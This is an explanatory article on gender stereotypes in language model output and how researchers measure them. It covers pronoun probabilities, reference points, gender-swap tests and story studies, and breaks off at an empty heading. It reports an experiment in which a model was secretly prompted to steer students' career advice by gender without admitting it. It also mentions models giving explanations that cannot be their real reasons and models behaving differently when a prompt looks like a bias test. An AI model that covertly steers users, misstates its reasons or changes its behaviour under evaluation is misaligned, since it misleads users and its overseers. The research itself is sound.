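# Gender and occupational stereotypes in language model output, and how models explain biased decisions

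## What a stereotyped continuation is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, after training on an enormous amount of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Human writing associates many jobs with one gender, and so does the models' output. In their stories, nurses tend to be women and carpenters tend to be men. The skew also matters outside fiction, because employers use language models to sort job applications. It does not always run in the traditional direction. Some recent models write about women far more often than women's share of the workforce would suggest, and some slightly favour female applicants. When users ask models to explain a choice, the models frequently give reasons that cannot account for it.

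A *stereotyped continuation is* text that a model adds to a prompt and that matches a common belief about what men or women do or are like. An *occupational stereotype* is the belief that a job belongs to one gender, and researchers measure it by asking people how male or female they consider the job. A single sentence about a female nurse is weak evidence of stereotyping, since most nurses are women and the sentence needs some pronoun. Stronger evidence comes from a pattern over many outputs, and its meaning depends on what the researcher compares it with.

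### From probabilities to words

Take an invented example. After the opening "The nurse said that", a model gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose "she" gets 0.70, "he" 0.15 and "they" 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 goes to everything else. The program draws one word in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. A whole story comes about this way, one draw at a time. The lean towards one pronoun fits into a single number, the log-odds:

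log[P(she)/P(he)] = log(0.70/0.15) ≈ 1.54

Log-odds of zero mean the two pronouns are equally likely, a positive number means "she" is more likely, and a negative number means "he" is. If the same model gives "she" 0.04 and "he" 0.60 after "The mechanic said that", the log-odds are −2.71. The gap of 4.25 between nurse and mechanic is the effect of the job title, since nothing else in the sentence differs.

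How stereotyped the output looks also depends on temperature, a setting in most systems that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a word. The log-odds at temperature T are the original log-odds divided by T. At T = 1, the invented nurse is "she" in about 82 of every 100 sentences that use either pronoun. At T = 0.5 the figure is 96, and at T = 0.2 it is nearly 100. The same model can therefore look much more stereotyped at a low temperature. For this reason, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) sampled stories at four temperatures in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. In their data, a higher temperature lowered the odds that a character of unstated gender came out female.

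Researchers can read a model's word probabilities directly, or let the model write and count the results. Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, used the first method. She gave five OpenAI models sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets", asked for a one-word answer, male or female, and added up the probabilities of the male and female words among the ten likeliest. This method is precise and takes little compute, but users hardly ever ask such a question, and the wording makes it obvious that gender is being tested. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used the second method. They asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs, each time in a fresh session, and inferred gender from the main character's name. Pronouns would have been less reliable, because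 a story may have several characters or a first-person narrator. In a hand check of 3,000 stories, the name method was 98.77% accurate. Counts are also noisy. With 75 stories, a true share of 50% women can easily be measured as anything from 39% to 61%, so a figure for one job in one model is less reliable than a pattern across all the jobs.

### Base models, post-training and chain of thought

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may well answer a question with more questions. *Post-training* is the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. Gadhia and colleagues worked with OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. In the first stage, the base model trains on about 2.1 million instructions paired with example responses.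 In the second, it trains on pairs of answers in which one counts as better. In the third, it works on tasks whose results a program can check, and it is rewarded for success. Each stage shifts the next-word probabilities, including those of "she" and "he".

Differences between a base model's output and an assistant's could come partly from how the prompts are worded. An assistant can follow an instruction to write a story about a chef, but a base model needs the beginning of a text to complete, so Gadhia and colleagues had to word the two prompts differently.

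Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. They generate it word by word, as they do the answer, and each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. It may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) treat it as an output that an overseer can inspect, without assuming that it describes the computation inside the model.

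### The word-vector studies

In 2016 the common tool for studying these associations was the word embedding, which turns each word into a list of numbers, a vector, so that words from similar contexts lie close together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took 300-number vectors trained on Google News articles, subtracted "he" from "she" and looked at where job titles fell along the resulting line. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay at the female end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher towards the male end. The arithmetic that correctly completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also produced the pair in the paper's title. Simple counting would have missed this, because people leave the expected gender unstated, and "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". The positions of the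 jobs agreed moderately with American crowd workers' judgements of which jobs are stereotypically male or female (a rank correlation of 0.51). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used a different method to build vectors from a large collection of web text. They reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had measured in people by reaction times, such as career words with male names and family words with female names. They also compared the vectors with employment data, and found that for 50 occupations, closeness to feminine words predicted the percentage of women among US workers.

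### Three reference points

The share of women in a model's stories can be evidence of bias only when compared with another number, the *reference point*. When the reference point is people's beliefs, most studies use ratings that the psychologists Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, on a scale from 1 (mostly female) to 7 (mostly male). Chen and colleagues turn a rating into a percentage with the formula (rating − 1)/6 × 100, so that 4 becomes 50% male and 5.2 becomes 70%. This conversion is convenient but goes a little beyond the data, because somebody who rates a job 5.2 has not estimated that 70% of its workers are men. The ratings are also more than twenty years old, and Bas notes that perceptions may have changed since.

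Official employment figures are the usual alternative, and in this literature they are nearly always American. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* lists 86.6 million men among 163.5 million employed people in 2025, or 53%. The 2025 average excludes October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection. The workforce as a whole is close to even, and large gaps appear only in individual occupations. The official occupational categories are often too broad. "Writers and authors" are one group in the official figures but have two entries in the ratings, and Gadhia and colleagues had to match "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations.

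The remaining reference point is *equal treatment*. This usually means 50% women and 50% men when the prompt leaves a character's gender open, and it means that gender does not affect the outcome when the model makes a decision about a person.

Verdicts on the same model can differ widely depending on the reference point, as an invented example with one job shows. Suppose that people's ratings of lawyers convert to 30% women, that 45% of employed lawyers are women, and that three models write stories about lawyers. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share of women in each model's stories and each reference point. A plus means that the stories have more women than the reference point.

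| Women in the model's stories | Against people's beliefs (30%) | Against employment (45%) | Against an even split (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −15 | −20 |
| 45% | +15 | 0 | −5 |
| 50% | +20 | +5 | 0 |

The model in the top row reproduces the stereotype exactly, so it exaggerates the male majority among real lawyers. This is *amplification*, a skew larger than the one in the reference point. The model in the bottom row treats the sexes evenly, so it overstates the number of women in the profession. No model can have a zero in every column, so the claim that a model "is biased about lawyers" is ambiguous until someone specifies which column is meant.

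Nearly all of this work treats gender as binary. Gadhia and colleagues explain that they do so because the employment statistics count only men and women. They drop stories without a recognisable gender when they calculate the odds of a female character. Chen and colleagues drop names that are evenly balanced between the sexes, and Bas allowed only "male" or "female" as an answer. The log-odds formula also leaves out "they". A model that gave "they" 0.83, "she" 0.07 and "he" 0.015 after "The nurse said that" would still have log-odds of 1.54, though it would seldom write a gendered pronoun.

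### Bias as a shift and bias as unfairness

These studies use the word "bias" in two senses. In the *descriptive* sense, it is a measured shift in which the output changes systematically with gender or departs systematically from a reference point. In the *normative* sense, it is unfairness. Arcuschin and colleagues explicitly adopt the descriptive sense and leave whether a given shift is wrong to the context and a later audit. A hospital that wants a realistic training scenario and a publisher that wants varied characters in a schoolbook could reasonably disagree about whether output in which 85% of nurses are female needs fixing.

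Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Caliskan study, made a similar distinction in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that some biases are prejudices, some are facts about the world, such as gender gaps in occupations, and some are harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, and that an algorithm has no good way to tell them apart. He concluded that removing associations from a model must damage how well it represents meaning, and that it is better to control how a system acts on them. Hal Daumé III, another language researcher, objected in a comment on the post that gender correlates with "doctor" but is hardly part of the word's meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues provided a partial counterexample when they removed much of the gender association from their word vectors, which could still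 be used to solve analogies and group related words. Their result is good evidence about word vectors on those tests, but weaker evidence about the full range of language tasks a modern model performs.

Employment figures do not settle what model output should look like either. Bas notes that an even gender split may misdescribe the world, while matching the statistics may help to keep the world as it is. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) argue that some professions have few women because of barriers that once kept them out, so even accurate output passes on an old injustice. Gadhia and colleagues avoid the dilemma by using the official figures as a reference point and stating that they are not a target for models to match.

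### The gender swap test

Workforce figures are of little use when a model judges a person, because a fair decision depends on the applicant and not on how many women already do the job. Researchers instead use a *gender swap test*, in which they give the model two inputs that differ only in gender and compare the results. Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs, each in a male and a female version. It accepts both versions of 600 and rejects both versions of 350. In 35 cases it accepts only the woman, and in 15 only the man. Only those last 50 cases show a difference between the two versions, and they make the acceptance rate 2 percentage points higher for women. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. For 35 against 15, it is below 1%.

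It is difficult to make two inputs differ only in gender. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated system changed the stated pronouns from "He/him" to "She/her", changed a first name from "Neil" to "Neila", or added an explicit marker, as in "male Director". These swaps are not equivalent. A name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, and "Neila" is much rarer than "Neil". An explicit "male" in a job title is unusual enough to stand out. In their hiring experiments, one kind of swap could have a significant effect in a model where another did not, which is a reason to distrust any conclusion based on a single kind.

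The test also works for stories. Gadhia and colleagues had models write about workers with the same job and education who differed only in stated gender, then compared how positive and how varied the texts were. Kotek and colleagues used ambiguous sentences about two workers and swapped both the pronoun and the order of the jobs, to separate the effect of gender from that of grammar.

### Level and order

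A model can write about too many women in every job and still rank the jobs from most female to most male just as people do. To capture the ranking, researchers use a rank correlation, commonly *Kendall's tau*. It takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether both lists put the pair in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). Leaving ties aside,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

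The result runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Here are five jobs with invented figures:

| Job | Male, by people's ratings | Male, in the model's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10% | 1% |
| Librarian | 25% | 5% |
| Lawyer | 60% | 15% |
| Chef | 65% | 12% |
| Carpenter | 95% | 70% |

Five jobs make ten pairs. Lawyer and chef are the only pair in opposite orders, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The average male share, however, is 51% in the ratings and under 21% in the stories. Tau and the averages are both needed to show that the stories largely keep the stereotyped order of the jobs while skewing strongly towards women.

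Real models behave much like this. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Chen and colleagues found a tau of 0.74 with people's ratings and 0.66 with employment figures. Its average male share was 19 points below the ratings and 14 below the employment figures. In all ten models they tested, the order of the jobs was closer to people's ratings than to employment figures. The margin was sometimes small, as with GPT-4o, where 0.57 against 0.54 is a difference of between one and two pairs of jobs in every hundred. Kotek and colleagues had found the same tendency in four models from 2023, clearly for "he" (0.67 against 0.5) and barely for "she" (0.49 against 0.46).

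Bas found the opposite, with all five of her models closest to the employment figures, further from people's ratings, and furthest from an even split. She used a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares percentages rather than rankings. If a model gives 90% male for some job, its divergence is 0.04 from a reference point of 80% and 0.37 from one of 50%. The divergence is never negative, so it cannot show which gender the model leans towards. Her two job lists also differed, with 404 entries for the ratings and 316 for employment, which may explain some of the gap. The finding that models follow beliefs more closely than facts therefore applies to how jobs are ranked, not to the percentages.

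## Sentences and stories about people at work

### Regard and sentiment in GPT-2's sentences

Research on open-ended model writing began by examining how favourably single sentences portrayed people. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave sentence openings to OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older Google model, which could only continue text. Five openings were about work, such as "The woman worked as", and five were about reputation, such as "The man was known for". The researchers also compared Black with white people and gay with straight people. In one published pair of completions, the man was a car salesman and the woman was a prostitute.

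Text was usually scored automatically with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative the language is, but this works poorly for sentences about jobs. Two popular programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although most people think badly of pimps. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined *regard*, which is positive, neutral or negative depending on how a sentence makes people think of the person in it. A sentence about a pimp with a happy friend has positive sentiment but negative regard, while a sentence about somebody known for kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. Under the scoring guidelines, being fired can lower the regard for a person because, unlike being laid off, it usually results from something the person did.

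Three people rated each of 360 completions on both scales. They saw "XYZ" in place of the group's name, so that the group would not influence them, though a pronoun could still reveal the gender. For the 302 completions with a clear majority rating, sentiment and regard had a rank correlation of 0.95 in sentences about reputation but only 0.70 in sentences about work. Sentences about reputation are full of adjectives, which affect both scales, whereas sentences about work are usually worded neutrally and judged in large part by the social standing of the job. For the work sentences, the scores from an off-the-shelf sentiment program had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's regard ratings.

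The researchers then trained a classifier on the rated sentences and ran it on 500 GPT-2 completions for each group and each kind of opening. GPT-2 described women less favorably than men after the work openings, where "prostitute" appeared frequently, and described men less favorably after the reputation openings. The Google model showed smaller differences overall. These gaps are rough estimates because the classifier mislabeled about a fifth of its test sentences, of which there were only 30.

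Regard also misses much of what people mean by an occupational stereotype. The guidelines count waitressing as neutral, so a model could give women and men completely different jobs with no gap in regard, as long as the jobs were about equally respectable. Detecting that difference requires counting how often the model gives each job to women and to men.

In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for stories about couples in which each partner had a given job. They used every possible pairing of 30 jobs, for 2,610 stories. Construction workers were men about four times as often as women, cheerleaders were women five times as often as men, and attorneys were almost evenly split. Because 95% of the stories had one man and one woman, the totals for the two sexes were nearly equal regardless of any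 bias in the model. The design could therefore show only how the model divided the jobs between men and women.

### More women, in the same order

Stories with a single main character don't have this constraint. Chen and colleagues collected 7,950 such stories from each of ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B. Women were typically the main character in 65% to over 80% of the stories. Across the ten models, at least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 jobs, and at least 80% were men in only 5. The median job is 47% male in American employment figures and 57% male in people's ratings, but it was less than 20% male in every model's stories. Even lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women. The average share of men was 29 percentage points below employment figures in Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, about twice the gap in Gemma 2 2B.

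Yet the jobs kept roughly the order that people give them. A single uniform shift could produce both results. For example, a model might start from common beliefs about jobs, and something in its training might then multiply the odds of a female character by six for every job. The odds are the number of women for every man, and multiplying them by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds. The figures here are invented.

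| Job | Women, by people's beliefs | Women per man | After multiplying by 6 | Women in the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 90% | 9 | 54 | 98% |
| Schoolteacher | 75% | 3 | 18 | 95% |
| Journalist | 50% | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 0.67 | 4 | 80% |
| Plumber | 10% | 0.11 | 0.67 | 40% |

The average share of women rises from 53% to 80%, and the jobs stay in the same order. The gap between secretaries and journalists shrinks from 40 points to 12, while the gap between lawyers and plumbers grows from 30 to 40. A reader of these stories would find women in nearly every job except the most traditionally male trades, where the old stereotype would be easy to see. At the female end, 95% and 98% are so close that chance could reverse their order in a sample of 75 stories per job, which would pull the rank correlation below its maximum. Real models may not apply one constant factor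 to all jobs.

The two findings require different remedies. A developer could bring the average back to 50% by lowering the odds of a female character equally in every job, but this would not change how the jobs rank. To change the ranking, the developer would have to adjust the odds by different amounts for different jobs, such as plumber and secretary.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the surplus of women, because 82% of the main characters were men in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training data. Gadhia and colleagues could separate the training stages properly in OLMo 3.

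Models do not overrepresent women in every setting. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender difference of only about 2% in stories covering 25 occupations, although the jobs with an imbalance more often had too many women than too many men. Female characters are less common in animal stories. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), six models completed about 23,800 stories with an animal as the main character, and in 57% of them the animal had no gender or a neutral pronoun such as "it". Only 3.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's animals and 1.7% of Gemini 2.5's were female. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65% of its stories, compared with 40% when people completed similar ones. So the surplus of women that Chen and colleagues found is not a general preference for female characters, and may be limited to human workers with full names.

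Gendered job patterns also persist in newer models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examines 10,000 fictional people generated by each of 12 models, including members of the GPT-5 family, and finds broadly similar stereotypes in all of them. Their strength varies, as measured by a score that adds up the differences between men and women over all occupations. A score of zero would mean the same spread of jobs for both. GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano were the most balanced, at 54, and Mistral-medium was the least, at 90.

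### When the prompt already gives the gender

Counting characters also doesn't show what a model writes when the prompt identifies the worker as a woman or a man. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had nine freely available models finish sentences such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are". The English versions used "he", "she" or "they". The models were from the Llama 3.1, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families, most of them in both a base and a post-trained version. The prompts covered 436 jobs in English and 813 in Italian, and two annotators read 4,500 of the completions.

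In English, many completions moved from the job to private life, as in a sentence about a finance manager who is married to a doctor and has two children. This happened in 23% of the completions about "she", 21% of those about "he" and 9% of those about "they". Remarks about looks were rare, but nearly all were about women. Praise differed more clearly between women and men. Psychologists distinguish *agentic* language, which concerns ambition, competence and independence, from *communal* language, which concerns warmth, care and trustworthiness. Communal language dominated the completions about women in almost all the models. In English, the post-trained versions tended to use more agentic language about women than the base versions did, but in most cases they also used more communal language.

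Casula and colleagues also computed which words most distinguished the completions about each gender from the rest. For women, the base models' lists contained "mother", "wife", "daughter" and "beautiful". Most of the post-trained models' lists lacked the family words. The list for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B instead included "respected", "passionate", "male", "dominate", "break" and "barrier", which seem typical of articles about women entering male-dominated trades. Such text praises the woman, but it may still present her as an exception in her job. "Woman" was on the women's list for all nine models, while "man" was on none of the men's lists. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' text treats men as the norm.

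The models made more basic errors in Italian. Most Italian job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as *avvocato* and *avvocata* for a lawyer, and some writers replace the ending with an asterisk to make the title neutral. The models never changed the gender of a man, but on average they changed the gender in 9% of the completions about women and 25% of those with neutral titles, nine times out of ten to masculine. (The paper's text gives an overall figure of 36.6% for Italian, which does not fit the averages in its table.) In English the rates were close to zero for women and 2% for "they", and the annotators included debatable cases in these counts, such as a woman who "aspires to be a foreman".

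The post-trained versions made the Italian errors more often than the base versions (12% against 5% for women, and 35% against 16% for neutral titles). They also used less agentic language about Italian women, the reverse of the English trend. Casula and colleagues suggest that developers focus post-training on English, which has side effects in other languages. Italian itself causes part of the problem, because some feminine job titles are uncommon and some share their endings with the names of tools. The models misread 12% of the feminine titles as something abstract, such as a business, compared with 2% of the masculine ones. Such errors can happen because a word is rare, and don't necessarily reflect a stereotype about women.

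### Direct questions and scripts in local languages

Nearly all the stories described so far were in English. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models with local opinion in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They asked 695 people who most often does each of 12 jobs and 10 household activities in their country. Answers were on a five-point scale from "almost always men" to "almost always women". Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and three built for Indian or African languages, answered the same questions. The models then wrote scripts for videos, podcasts and films about a person in each role, without any instruction about gender.

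The direct answers matched local opinion well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The scripts matched it less well because they contained more men. Averaged over the 22 roles, the male share was 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the scripts. Studies of film and television found a male share of about 75%. The largest jump was for cooks, from 16% male to 79%, but this figure may be inaccurate because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". The percentages for direct answers are all approximate because the researchers converted them from a five-point scale, counting "most often men" as 75% male.

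The language of the prompt made a large difference:

| Country and language | Male share when asked | Male share in scripts |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| United States, English | 41% | 51% |
| India, English | 47% | 51% |
| Kenya, English | 45% | 51% |
| Nigeria, English | 43% | 51% |

The shifts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili are statistically clear, the American one is borderline, and the others could be due to chance. A developer who tested a model for the Indian market only with English prompts would miss most of the skew that Hindi speakers get.

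Kazemi and colleagues think the models reproduce the films and programmes in their training data. One Swahili result supports the idea that training text matters. UlizaLlama3, a model for Kenya whose extra training came largely from conversations with pregnant women and new mothers, was the only model that shifted towards women, although its shift was only borderline significant. Grammar may also contribute. The Hindi prompt printed in the paper has masculine verb forms because the Hindi word for "person" is masculine. But this cannot explain the results in Yoruba or Swahili, whose pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she".

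The human respondents in the comparison were recruited through Facebook advertisements. They were younger, more urban and better educated than their countries as a whole, and only 30 were American. Their answers still correlated at 0.95 with official figures for American jobs. For India, the correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer. Official surveys tend to undercount women in informal work, so the low overall correlation does not show that the respondents were wrong.

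Even in English, 51% male is far from the large female majorities in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of roles, the stated nationality, the language and the method of identifying gender. Their scoring also treats scripts with no clearly male or female main character as halfway between the two, which pulls the averages towards 50%. The two studies used mostly different models, and neither result can be generalised to all stories by language models.

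Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, make this easier to untangle by scoring the number of women and the stereotyping of jobs separately. For each job they calculate

balance = P(woman) − P(man)

stereotype = P(the gender people expect in the job) − P(the other gender)

and then average each score over 18 jobs, of which 8 are traditionally female and 10 traditionally male. Twelve models chose a gendered word for each job directly, wrote stories and wrote news reports. In English, the stereotype score was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the direct choices and between 0.1 and 0.4 for the stories. For the news reports it was about zero, with a balance above 0.6. With these 18 jobs, that combination is possible only if women outnumbered men, on average, even in the traditionally male jobs. The low stereotype score for news thus goes together with a very large surplus of women.

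The other languages gave different results. French stories had a balance below −0.4, which means many more men than women, though only nine of the twelve models contributed French text. In Chinese, the stereotype score ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, with little difference between direct choices, stories and news.

### From a biased assistant to students' essays

Stereotypes in model output would matter more if people carried them over into their own writing. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested this with 123 students, who each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduate's biography came in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty students wrote without AI, 41 had help from a neutral assistant, and 42 had help from a strongly biased one. Both assistants were the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave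 the biased one a hidden prompt to steer men towards traditionally male jobs and women towards traditionally female jobs without admitting it. They instructed the neutral one to rely on the graduate's experience and avoid gender stereotypes, so it also differed from an ordinary chatbot.

The students chatted with the assistant at least three times and then wrote the final text themselves. The researchers counted a recommended job as stereotyped if people of the graduate's gender hold more than 60% of such jobs in the United States. In the biased group, 71% of the essays recommended a stereotyped job, compared with 45% in the group without AI and 39% in the neutral group. The difference between the neutral group and the group without AI could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that a neutral assistant makes people's writing less stereotyped.

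The biased assistant mainly affected essays about the female graduates. With it, 70% of the essays about women recommended a traditionally female job, compared with 15% with the neutral assistant. For essays about men, 74% recommended a traditionally male job with the biased assistant and 62% with the neutral one. The neutral group also recommended traditionally male jobs to 60% of the women, so its low stereotyping score partly reflects a tendency to recommend those jobs regardless of gender.

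The wording of the essays changed in a similar way. A classifier sorted the sentences into agentic and communal ones, and the researchers compared the average share of agentic sentences:

| Group | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 3 points |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 24 points |

The students without AI already wrote less agentically about women than about men. The biased assistant widened this gap by making the writing about women even less agentic. The writing about men did not differ significantly between the groups.

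These numbers show that students will adopt an assistant's strong bias. They do not estimate how an everyday assistant affects people's writing, because the bias came from a prompt written to produce it. Hossain and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier German study of AI-assisted student writing, which found no transfer of bias, probably because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias. The effect of the milder and less consistent skews in ordinary chatbots is still unknown. If it exists, writers may not be aware of it. None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions, and on average they rated its influence on their career recommendations slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant did.

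## Choosing whom "he" or "she" refers to

A language model writing a story about a nurse supplies the nurse's gender, but when a text already contains "he" or "she", the model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. Linguists call this pronoun resolution, or coreference resolution. Models have to do it when they summarise a report or answer a question about an email. If a model gets a pronoun wrong, its summary may credit a nurse with a doctor's decision.

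Sometimes only knowledge of the world shows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. WinoBias, a set of 3,160 English sentences that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to occupations. Each sentence contains a stereotypically male job, a stereotypically female job and a pronoun. In Type 1 sentences, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", grammar allows both readings, but common sense suggests the physician. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", grammar alone shows that "him" is the physician, because a pronoun for the secretary would have to be "himself".

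Replacing "him" with "her" doesn't change the correct answer, but it turns a sentence that fits the stereotype into one that contradicts it. The usual score is the difference between the two accuracies:

gap = accuracy when the sentence fits the stereotype − accuracy when it contradicts the stereotype

In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan ran the test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were OpenAI's current models then but are now obsolete. Kotek and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 got 34% of the sentences that contradicted stereotypes wrong and 12% of those that fit them. GPT-4 got 26% and 8% wrong. GPT-4 made fewer errors and had a smaller gap between the two rates (18 points instead of 22), but its error rate was about 3.2 times as high on the contradicting sentences as on the fitting ones, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-3.5.

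Even at the time, the figures were hard to interpret. WinoBias is in a public code repository, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought it very likely that both models had trained on all of it. A model that has memorised the answers can score well on these sentences and still follow the stereotype in new ones, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, raises the same concern and adds that the mix of jobs in WinoBias differs considerably from that of the American workforce. Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models used "he" less and neutral pronouns more when the prompt contained hints that gender bias was being evaluated.

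### Four versions of one sentence

Kotek and colleagues therefore wrote new sentences, all of them ambiguous. A doctor phones a nurse, or a nurse phones a doctor, "because she was late" or "because he was late", and the model has to say who was late. Since neither job is the correct answer, the useful information is how the model's answers change across the four versions. The table shows what a model would answer if it consistently followed one strategy.

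| Who phones whom | Pronoun | Always the subject | Always the object | The likelier latecomer | The stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor phones nurse | she | doctor | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| Nurse phones doctor | she | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| Doctor phones nurse | he | doctor | nurse | nurse | doctor |
| Nurse phones doctor | he | nurse | doctor | nurse | doctor |

A model's answer to one sentence shows almost nothing about how it chose. In the top row, "nurse" could come from the stereotype, from a habit of picking the object, or from an assumption that the person with less power is the one in trouble for being late. Comparing answers across all four versions distinguishes these strategies. A model that always picks the subject changes its answer when the jobs trade places, whatever the pronoun. A model that goes by plausibility answers "nurse" every time. Only a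 model that follows the stereotype gives answers that depend solely on the pronoun. A model that answers at random produces no pattern, and one that detects the ambiguity can point it out.

The researchers wrote 15 such frames with 30 jobs, including a dentist with a dental hygienist, a chef with a cake decorator and a pilot with a flight attendant. They chose the jobs by how strongly people associate them with men or women, and paired jobs similar enough that the pronoun could refer to either person. Each frame had four versions, making 60 sentences. They ran each sentence three times, in a new session each time, on four publicly available models from 2023 that the paper does not name. This gave 180 answers per model.

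### What the models chose

The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male one when it was "he". (The abstract gives this as "3-6 times".) All four models behaved alike, and the order of the jobs made no significant difference. The models mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous in only 5% of their answers. When the researchers then asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the models agreed in 64% to 85% of cases and the fourth in 26%. When the models explained their choices, the reasons they gave often could not have been the real ones.

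It is tempting to conclude from 6.8 and 3.4 that the stereotype about women is twice as strong, and Kotek and colleagues do argue that the models confine women to a narrower range of jobs. Eleven jobs, among them doctor, carpenter, pilot and professor, went to "he" but reached "she" less than 20% of the time. Only seven, among them nurse, librarian and receptionist, showed the reverse. But there is another possible explanation. Read the two figures as odds of one job against the other, and suppose that the pronoun favours the matching job by 4.81 to 1 in both directions. Suppose also that the models lean towards the female job by 1.41 to 1 whatever the pronoun is, perhaps because the person who is late or needs a reminder sounds like the junior one. Then

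odds with "she" = 4.81 × 1.41 ≈ 6.8

odds with "he" = 4.81 / 1.41 ≈ 3.4

An equally strong stereotype for both sexes, combined with a mild general preference, would produce the published figures. This combination would also tend to leave more male jobs than female jobs below the 20% line. The pronoun has a large effect under either interpretation.

The models of 2023 could match a pronoun to the right person when names made gender plain, even when the answer went against the stereotype. The researchers tested this with 120 sentences, such as one where John, the nurse, phones Mary, the doctor, because "she" was late. Half of the sentences contradicted the stereotype. The models chose the right name in 97% to 99% of all the sentences, so even if every error fell in the half that contradicted the stereotype, the worst model got about 94% of that half right. This indicates that the models used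 the stereotype as a default when the text left the pronoun's referent open, and were not simply bad at pronouns.

The models ranked the jobs more like people's ratings than like American employment figures. Thirty jobs make 435 pairs, so the difference in Kendall's tau amounts to about 37 pairs for "he" and only six or seven for "she", which is too few to mean much. The design is also an awkward way to rank jobs because each job appeared with only one other, so how often the models chose "doctor" depends partly on the alternative being "nurse".

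The study is also small. The models gave the same answer all three times in 90% of cases, so the repetitions added little and the evidence effectively comes from 15 frames. Nobody can rerun the test on the same models without knowing which they were. Job stereotypes are also a proxy for gender bias, so something else associated with these jobs could explain part of the result. Most of the male jobs outrank the female jobs they are paired with, as the executive outranks the secretary, so a model that linked "he" with seniority would produce much the same pattern. Some pairs, such as the carpenter and the interior decorator, are closer in rank, but there are too few to separate the effect of rank from that of gender.

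### Filling in the pronoun

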